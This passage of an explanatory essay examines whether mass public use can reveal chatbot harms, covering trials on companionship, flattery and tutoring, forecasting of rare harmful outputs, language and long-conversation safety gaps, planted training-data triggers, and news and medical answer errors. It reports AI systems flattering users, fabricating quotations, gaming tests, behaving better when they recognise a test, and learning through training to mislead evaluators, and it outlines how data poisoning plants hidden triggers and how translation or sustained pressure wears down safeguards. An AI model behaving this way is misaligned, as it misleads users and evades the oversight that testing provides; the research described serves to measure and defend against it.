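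Across the whole trial, both loneliness and time spent with others fell slightly. Fang and her co-authors acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both declines, because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger British trial, in which 2,028 adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, for instance by expressing emotion and interest in them, while others were cold and formal.

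At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations increased in all groups and was about 6 points higher with the warmer versions. In 23% of participants, attachment grew while enjoyment declined, which the researchers consider a possible sign of dependence.

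The estimated difference in emotional health between people who used the warm and cold versions was zero, with a margin of about 0.05 standard deviations, so a large effect within one month is unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had only one conversation. Compared with them, the people who discussed politics had improved and those who discussed their emotions had not, which looks more like a missed benefit than harm. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

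In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 participants to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to join a control group that played word games. Both groups did this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health. But with about 90 people per group, the 16/d² rule implies that the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.42 standard deviations or more, although repeated surveys would have improved its sensitivity somewhat. The result is therefore reassuring about large effects over three weeks, but the trial could easily have missed small ones.

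*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews an experiment in which a companion chatbot relieved loneliness over a week and a six-week study in which students who received a wellness chatbot fared better than those who did not. In another study it covers, texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. A chatbot may therefore help someone who would otherwise be alone, but leave them worse off if they use it instead of calling a friend.

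Studies lasting a year are harder to carry out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with people. The researchers did not assign anyone to use the app, so people whose social lives were already deteriorating may have kept using it. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the people who left. A trial that lost participants at the same rate would have to recruit about 4,300 people per group to finish with 1,600.

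### Advice that flatters

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of a single flattering conversation. In one of their two experiments, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants described the two versions as objective or fair about equally often.

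The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of flattery. The researchers told the critical version to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and unjustified, so some of the difference may come from people backing down under criticism.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 1,364 American participants. Some discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot 12 times over three weeks, while others had no chatbot. People who talked to the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral version (d = 0.20). They spent as much time with other people as before and did not feel significantly less understood by them.

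With about 340 people per group, 0.20 is close to the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. The researchers had also registered this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. They leave open whether the effect would grow or level off over months or years.

Other trials of advice have found little lasting harm. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and the rest discussed hobbies. About 75% of those who discussed a personal problem later said they had followed the advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no different from that of the hobby group. This is good evidence about the effects of one conversation, but it can't show what happens to someone who asks for advice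 every day.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot that had information about them from a survey or earlier conversations, and others used one that did not. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot changed over the five days, mainly because of repeated use rather than personalisation. Because everyone used a chatbot, comparing the groups cannot show how the advice affected the rest of their lives.

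### Learning and the loss of skill

Grades are a more objective measure than people's reports of their feelings. In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland gave some classes a chatbot tutor that could draw on their course materials. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned the tutor among 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities by 0.90. Across all courses, the estimated drop in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support.

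A student in one of these classes would see only their own grade and have no reason to blame the tutor, especially if they had never opened it. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access used the tutor even once. If they alone accounted for the average loss of 0.29 standard deviations, each would have lost about 1.9, which is hard to believe. Either the tutor affected classes in some other way, perhaps by changing how instructors taught, or the estimate is wrong.

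The 16/d² rule also assumes that researchers assign individuals, but here they assigned instructors. Students with the same instructor tend to get similar grades. If the correlation between those grades were 0.1, the 2,379 students would provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. Without further adjustments, the trial could then reliably detect only effects of about 0.34 or more.

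Several experiments with other tutors have found benefits. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports that a tutor raised the test performance of 334 university students by 0.23 standard deviations. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), the helpful tools included tutors that guided students' reasoning and withheld final answers. By contrast, few of the Maryland instructors turned off the setting that gave students direct answers.

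Students may not notice a benefit either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI raised the share of test questions students answered correctly by 7.2 percentage points, but their assessments of their own knowledge did not improve. If people can't notice a gain of that size after one session, they are unlikely to notice a gradual loss.

Most of these studies measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost skills they already had. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which a general-purpose chatbot improved people's work while they were using it but made them worse at working alone afterwards, though they note that a tutor designed with safeguards may avoid this. Detecting such a loss requires testing people without the chatbot. People who always have one available seldom take such a test, and their finished work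 may improve while their own ability declines.

### Effects that exist only across a population

Some effects cannot be found in one person's records, however long they are. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot to improve their cover letters, and 60 receive the same structure and nearly the same opening. Each letter may be better than the original, but only an employer who reads all 100 can see that they have become alike.

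*Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) gives a similar, hypothetical example in which several teams in an organisation use a writing assistant. Each text suits its purpose, but over time the same narrative structures appear in unrelated work. Skumanich and Kim propose monitoring for such patterns but do not measure how common they are.

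Opinions could converge in the same way if many people get advice from similar models. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. One such reply affects a single dispute, but millions of them could shift what a society considers acceptable behaviour. The experiment shows that the models lean in the same direction, but it does not show that public opinion has moved.

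A well-designed study of similarity would randomly assign whole schools or workplaces, because the effect concerns how similar people's work is to other people's. Researchers could give some schools a chatbot for a year, then have pupils at all the schools write on the same subject without one and measure how similar each pair of essays is. Two hundred essays make 19,900 pairs, but they provide much less evidence than 19,900 independent measurements would, since each essay appears in 199 pairs and pupils at the same school influence one another. The strength of the evidence depends mostly on the number of schools. If pupils in the comparison schools used chatbots at home, or read a lot of text written with them, the study would underestimate the effect.

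Teachers and editors, who read many people's work, might notice without a study that it was becoming more similar. They would find it harder to tell how much of the change chatbots had caused, unless they had kept comparable work from before 2022.

### Whether users notice dependence

Defenders of public probing can reply that people notice and report their own dependence, and the trials partly support this. Fang and Kirk both measured attachment by asking participants, who could report feeling sad or distressed without the chatbot. At the end of Kirk's trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the model even though it took extra time, and those who did had reported much more sadness at parting. Kirk and colleagues also mention that users were reportedly distressed when companion apps had outages or changed their service. An interruption lets people briefly compare life with and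 without the chatbot, which may be why it prompts complaints.

A person who knows they are attached to a chatbot may still not know what the attachment is doing to them. In Ibrahim's trial, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated their contact with other people lower. Someone in that position is more likely to think their friends have become less satisfying than to think a chatbot has raised their expectations. They also have little reason to complain about the chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled versions, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

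Posts about dependence also come from people who have recognised a problem, and whose cases are probably more severe. Researchers can learn of a danger from such posts, as they did from the early accounts of delusions, but they can't use them to detect a small change in the average user.

A careful user could run a personal trial by tossing a coin each week to decide whether to use the chatbot and recording their mood every day. Over several months, this might reveal an effect on mood that fades within days of stopping. It would not work for a lost skill, which may take much longer to return.

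### How long a study would have to run

Users' own reports are enough to show that they feel sad when a conversation ends, or that they have tried to cut down their use and failed. Researchers need a comparison group to show that the chatbot made users lonelier, changed their judgement or weakened a skill. To find out whether it affects how similar people's writing or opinions are, they have to compare whole communities.

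Longer trials can detect gradual effects with far fewer people. Suppose an effect grows steadily by 0.1 standard deviations a year. After four weeks it would be about 0.008 standard deviations, and by the 16/d² rule a trial would need roughly 270,000 people per group to detect it. After one year a trial would need 1,600 per group, and after three years fewer than 200. The four-week trials could have missed an effect that would be substantial within a few years.

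Real effects may not grow steadily. Kirk's participants lost some of their enthusiasm within a month, and a harm could also fade as people get used to the technology. Researchers need several measurements over at least a year to tell whether an effect is growing or levelling off. For loneliness and dependence, surveys every three months for a year would probably answer the main question. A study of skills would have to last a whole course or training period, then test people without help some months later. Studies of experienced professionals, or of changes in how a society writes or thinks, may need at least two or three years.

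Keeping the comparison group away from chatbots for that long would be difficult, because ordinary software increasingly includes them. Researchers could instead pay a random half of participants to stop using chatbots. If the payment persuaded only one person in five to stop, the average difference between the groups would be a fifth of the true effect, and detecting a true effect of d = 0.1 would require 25 times as many participants, or 40,000 per group.

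The chatbots would also change during the study. Ibrahim and colleagues used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT during their experiments. Their finding may still apply to newer models that flatter people to a similar degree, and researchers can measure how much a model flatters people much faster than they can repeat a long trial.

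## Whether millions of users cover the inputs that matter

Even a three-year trial can measure only the failures its participants trigger, and public testing has the same limit. People may miss a failure because the model gives a bad answer to an ordinary question so rarely that few of them see it, or because the bad answer is common but only follows an input that almost nobody types. Having millions of users largely solves the problem of rare answers but helps much less with rare inputs.

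### Rare bad answers to ordinary questions

A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The elicitation probability of an input is the chance that a single answer to it shows a given behaviour. If a question gets a dangerous answer 3 times in 1,000, its elicitation probability is 0.3%, and a tester who asks it once will almost certainly see nothing wrong.

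*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, another small model, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

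An automated judge labelled the 10,000 answers to each request. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even with a perfectly safe model. But it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms can explain only a small part of Llama's 74%, unless the judge made more mistakes with Llama's answers.

A large number of users has much the same effect as one person asking the same thing 10,000 times, which no ordinary user does. If people ask a chatbot a million questions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten million questions, the chance is over 99.99%. People send language models billions of queries a day, so a failure this rare could happen thousands of times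 daily.

A user who gets such an answer may have trouble convincing anyone else. A sceptic who repeats the question 1,000 times has only a 0.1% chance of seeing the harmful answer, whereas anyone could reproduce the car-wash mistake in seconds.

Users also phrase the same question differently, and the wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 requests. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who tries only one wording can easily miss a failure that users will soon run into.

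### Forecasting failures before release

A developer would rather find these failures before its users do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict them from a small test. The method first estimates the elicitation probability of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text. It then fits a line to the ten highest probabilities, relating each one to how rare such queries are, and extends the line to the number of queries that users will send.

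The line is straight only after Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They use this score because the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls in a nearly straight line as that score rises. So if the riskiest query has a probability of 10⁻ᵏ, k shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third each time queries become ten times rarer, it will be about 2.7 for one query in 10,000, a probability of 0.2%, and about 1.8 for one in 100,000, a probability of 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably find no failures, but 100,000 user queries would probably include one that fails about once in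 every 60 tries.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all test sizes, some as small as 100 queries, 72% of forecasts for the single riskiest query were that close. About a third of those forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high because it falsely reassures the developer.

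The method assumes that each kind of query is as likely to appear in testing as in real use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this assumption is false, though they point out that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it.

A small test can also miss a rare kind of prompt by chance. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a chatbot that is likely to fail on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum then applied the forecasting method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, to predict the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested.

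Sampling thousands of answers to every query also takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues needed fewer answers because they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity so that it failed more often, sampled from this less safe version, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the less safe version is 1,000 times as likely to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Outsiders can't do this with most commercial chatbots, because it requires access to the model itself.

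### What a clean record rules out

Kaur applies the rule of three to tests that find no failures. The rule holds because, if the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

If 100,000 conversations contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 100,000, or 0.003%. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, chose roughly this rate as the lowest at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour. At OpenAI, they took real ChatGPT conversations and had a newer model write the next reply. They acknowledge that a million such conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

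The limit applies only to the average over the kinds of input in the sample. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is in Wolof, a West African language, and the chatbot fails in a tenth of those. The overall failure rate is one in a million, and a random sample of a million conversations has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Testers who collect only English conversations learn nothing about failures in Wolof, however many they collect.

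### Less-used languages

Translation was once an easy way around a chatbot's safeguards. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that translating unsafe English requests into languages with little training text raised the requests' success rate against a widely used model from under 1% to 79%.

This gap has since almost closed in the strongest models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had perfect safety scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), in English and on a set of prompts in four languages. The 12 other models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the four-language set than in English, on a scale from 0 to 1. A quarter of that set was in English, so this average understates the difference between English and the other three languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 on the four-language set, which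 implies a score of about 0.49 in the other three.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages, including Wolof, using scenarios that people from the countries concerned had checked for realism. GPT-5.6 Luna's replies scored 96.7% for safety in the African languages and 98.8% in English, though the judge was another OpenAI model and may have favoured Luna. The gap was wider for Gemini 3.6 Flash (82.7% against 87.8%) and much wider for Llama 3.1 8B (32.2% against 76.0%).

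Some models failed to help with harmful requests only because their replies were garbled or incomplete. Azime and colleagues warn that a test that ignores language quality may count such replies as refusals. This accidental protection could disappear as a model gets better at the language, unless its safety training improves too.

The model in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* gave unsafe answers to none of 75 English prompts but to 35 of 375 translated ones (9.3%). By the rule of three, the true English rate could still be as high as 4%, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. However, one program translated the prompts and another labelled the answers. Speech models also do worse outside English. *RedVox* (2026) reports unsafe replies in 5.1% of English tests and 10.0% of tests in other languages.

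Swahili and Hausa have tens of millions of speakers, so people probably trigger these failures, but a post about them in Hausa may never reach the developer or the English-language press. For languages with only a few thousand speakers, perhaps nobody has tried the relevant request.

### Long conversations and unusual combinations

Some users talk to a chatbot for hours, but most testers do not. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes tests of 20 turns and acknowledges that many people have far longer sessions.

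In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had three models each talk to a copy of itself, which played a user who kept pressing a harmful request. Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st it was 15% to 44%. The share of safe replies kept falling even as the simulated user's messages became less openly harmful, perhaps because each model was building on what it had already conceded. The experiment used only two harmful requests and one automated judge, and none of the models was among the strongest available.

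The decline also appears in conversations with people. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from 18 users who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and had newer models write the next reply at various points. When they included 350 more of the earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. They had selected harmful conversations, so these rates are much higher than in ordinary use. For GPT-5.4, they estimated that each additional 100 messages raised the rate of replies that encouraged delusions by about 4 percentage points, even after allowing for what the chatbot had said earlier.

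Salmani and Lewis saw safety decline with every model and request they tested, so a few long conversations would be enough to reveal the problem. Users don't have to try every long conversation, which not even ChatGPT's users could do. If a user and a chatbot each had only two possible things to say at every turn, there would be 2,048 different conversations of 11 messages and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ of 101 messages. The bigger difficulty for the public is that such conversations are private and nobody else can easily repeat them. OpenAI calls recognising risks that become clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

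Failures that depend on an unusual combination of circumstances are harder to cover. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) uses four versions of 670 harmful requests, written in English or Korean and with American or Korean places and institutions. The models generally helped less with the requests in Korean, which is the reverse of the usual language gap. In some models, moving the scenario to Korea weakened this effect. Removing the jailbreak tricks from the requests reversed the effect of language in the open-source models. Someone who tested language, setting and jailbreaks separately would have wrongly predicted the results of several combinations.

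Twenty yes-or-no features of a conversation, such as whether the user is upset or has mentioned a child, can combine in over a million ways, and 30 can combine in over a billion. Users have enough conversations to try a billion combinations, but most of those conversations will repeat the common ones.

### Hidden triggers

Someone who can add material to a model's training data may be able to plant a trigger, a word or phrase that sets off behaviour the model otherwise never shows. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), researchers planted a harmless trigger in a small model, Qwen3-8B. They told a copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other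 users, the newly trained model answered in German in 72.0% of tests that mentioned Michael and in none of the others.

Clarke and colleagues think that adding harmless data strengthened the effect because the ordinary lists provided a contrast. When every example mentioned Michael, the data didn't show whether the German went with the name or with the task of listing numbers. The additional examples had the task without the name, so the model learned to connect German with Michael. A developer who tested the suspicious lists for harm by training a model on them alone would have found none.

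The same thing can happen with harmful behaviour. In another experiment, training only on examples of a model gaming its tests had almost no wider effect. Training on a mix of those and ordinary examples raised the share of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only when the model received the instruction that had accompanied the gaming examples in training.

Users would soon discover a trigger as common as the name Michael, but an attacker could choose one that nobody would type by accident. There are about 95 million billion strings of 12 lower-case letters. If users tried a billion different ones every day, they would need about 260,000 years to try them all.

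Users may sometimes discover a trigger by entering something close to it. Clarke and colleagues found that an instruction similar to the one used in training set off some of the misaligned behaviour. They worked with small models and planted the triggers themselves, so it is unknown how many released chatbots, if any, contain one.

### What users and automated search add

Users are still much better than a fixed test at covering everyday life. They ask about their own jobs, illnesses and families, in wording that testers would be unlikely to think of, and they send far more messages than any company could write in advance. Kaur found much the same on a small scale when comparing benchmarks with real queries.

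Users' messages also look less like tests. Williams and colleagues asked a model to decide whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so its results can make it look safer than it is.

Automated search can reach inputs that people would never try. A program can change a prompt thousands of times, keeping the changes that bring the model closer to a failure, and end up with a string of characters that looks like nonsense. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and may miss others because it looks at the wrong kind of input. It would also struggle to find a planted trigger if near misses had no effect, because there would be no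 sign that it was getting closer.

Finding a failure through a search also doesn't show how common it is. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this while still concentrating on the worst cases. They start with random prompts, keep those that come closest to the failure, generate variations on them and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps one prompt in ten, the prompts that remain represent one in 1,000 of the original distribution.

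In one study, researchers needed as few as 200 tests of a model to estimate how often it would produce extremely long replies. But they built their prompts from random word fragments, and the estimates changed considerably when they built the prompts differently. They warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use. Their method helps compare models on the same set of strange inputs, but estimating how often users will see a failure requires a sample of what users type.

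### How to measure coverage

The number of users is a poor measure of coverage, because a million people may all try similar things. A provider could instead sort a sample of conversations by language, length and subject. Fifty languages, four lengths and 20 subjects would make 4,000 groups. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 in every group would take 3,000 conversations without a failure per group, or 12 million in all. The provider would have to search for conversations in the rare groups, since a random sample would contain very few of them.

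A provider can use a random sample of conversations to estimate what share of future conversations will be of a kind the sample doesn't include. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the size of the sample. If 2,000 kinds appear exactly once among 100,000 conversations, about 2% of future conversations will be of a new kind. The result depends on how finely the provider sorts the conversations, so the provider would have to publish its categories too.

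Outsiders could do something similar with WildChat, although its conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues used it to predict how often newer OpenAI models would misbehave, and their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat can't include uses that people have taken up since it was collected, and it may contain few of the longest or most private conversations.

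Neither method shows whether anyone would report a failure. To find that out, a company could plant harmless quirks in a released model. One quirk might make the model answer in German whenever someone mentions a particular village, while others might require a rarer word, a less-used language or a conversation of over 100 messages. The company could then check its records for how often users set off each quirk and search public posts for the ones they reported.

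If the public reported every quirk that 10,000 people a day set off but none that only ten did, the company would know roughly how rare a failure must be to escape notice. It could use that estimate instead of the guesses that now go into N × t × r × s. The estimate would probably be too optimistic for dangerous failures, because an unexpected reply in German is easy to recognise, amusing and safe to post.

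## Whether users can tell that a convincing answer is wrong

Anyone can see that a reply is in the wrong language, but a wrong dose or filing deadline is harder to spot because people usually ask about such things when they don't know the answer. If the reply is fluent and confident, they see nothing to report. People who would recognise the mistake have little reason to ask, since they already know the answer. So the chance that a user recognises the failure, r in the formula N × t × r × s, may be close to zero for nearly everyone who triggers it.

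### What it takes to check an answer

Any user can check some errors in seconds. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, reports that in May 2025 ChatGPT told a Finnish broadcaster that Francis was the current pope, although he had died in April. But people have to suspect an error before they check, and Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

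Other errors take an expert to catch. In the same study, the AI search engine Perplexity said that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither forbids nor expressly permits it. A Czech family lawyer would notice the error, but a couple hoping to have a child might believe the answer and give up.

Sometimes only a later outcome reveals the error, as when ChatGPT told Bowen Wan that the pain in her head was not dangerous. But most people who get such bad advice will never learn that it was wrong. Suppose a chatbot tells everyone with a certain symptom to stay at home, although one in 50 of them has a dangerous illness. The other 49 will recover and may well recommend the chatbot to their friends.

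### News answers checked by journalists

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), for example a link that did not support the claim, so the 45% is not the share of false answers. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context. Gemini did much worse than the others on sourcing, but all four were about equally inaccurate.

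Chatbots did better on simple questions. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which had kept changing. Readers are also less likely to know the right figure when a story is still developing.

Many of the errors looked like good journalism. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave three quotations, but it had apparently made up two and altered the third. Across the study, 12% of the answers with direct quotations had significant problems with them. The assistants also refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. Gemini told another broadcaster that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. In fact, two astronauts had spent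 nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days. A user who half remembered the story might have decided that their memory was wrong.

The journalists worked for the broadcasters whose reporting the assistants were using, and the EBU was campaigning for AI companies to be held to account. They also asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users do. These are reasons to be careful with the exact percentages, but some errors, such as inventing a quotation or naming a dead pope as the current one, are hard to dispute.

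The study did not test whether ordinary readers would have noticed the errors. Surveys cited by the EBU and BBC suggest many would not. Just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and among Americans who get news from chatbots, only 24% found it easy to tell what was true.

### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, came closer to measuring whether users can tell that an answer is wrong. They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants named the conditions that might be relevant and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action in each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed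 the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website. When they gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot did better than the chatbot users at naming conditions and about as well at choosing an action.

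Part of the gap arose because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many participants did not include it in their final answer.

On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Had they picked blindly from the model's suggestions, the share would have stayed at about 34%, so they were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. (The comparison is rough, because participants could add ideas of their own.)

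Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could see the other's conversation, and the second answer would have sounded reasonable to someone who thought they had a migraine. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But another deliberately held back a detail and later used it to test the model's suggestions, and some steered a conversation away from a mistake.

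The participants were not really ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models know more medicine, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether that would help real users, since the 2024 models already did well when tested alone. The researchers also ran the test with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A developer who relied on them would have missed most of the difficulty that real people had.

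### Training that rewards persuasive answers

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. If the judges cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones, the training may reward answers that only look correct.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments with models that answered questions and wrote programs. Training on an imperfect reward taught the models to exploit human evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the models were wrong. The researchers then tried a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the models had learned to give correct answers but not to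 explain them convincingly, so evaluators often said they were unsure.

In a 2025 paper cited by the EBU and BBC, OpenAI researchers argued that models guess because training and tests reward a guess more than an admission of uncertainty. The flattering GPT-4o update that year showed that rewarding users' approval could also go wrong in a released product. Neither result shows how persuasive current models' errors are. Finding out would require repeating the 2024 experiment with those models.

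### How often current models guess

A chatbot that admits it does not know has also failed to answer, but the user can see that without any expertise. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often models admit they do not know. The company asks each model 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software, and the model may decline to answer.

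The company's "hallucination rate" is easily misread. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not correct:

wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one, rather than the share of all its answers that are wrong.

In October 2026 the hallucination rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second for factual accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but its hallucination rate at maximum effort was 59%.

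A model can answer more questions correctly than its rivals and still give more wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in October, with 68% of questions right. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. The remaining 10% were partly right or not attempted. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was therefore 22 ÷ 32, or about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Leaving partly right answers aside, about 24% of the answers Fable gave were wrong, against 7% of Carbon's. Users who can check the answers may prefer Fable, but those who can't would probably be safer with Carbon.

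These questions are much harder than those most people ask, partly because the company has removed questions that nearly every model could answer. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a user will encounter an error in an ordinary conversation.

### Why invented legal citations become public

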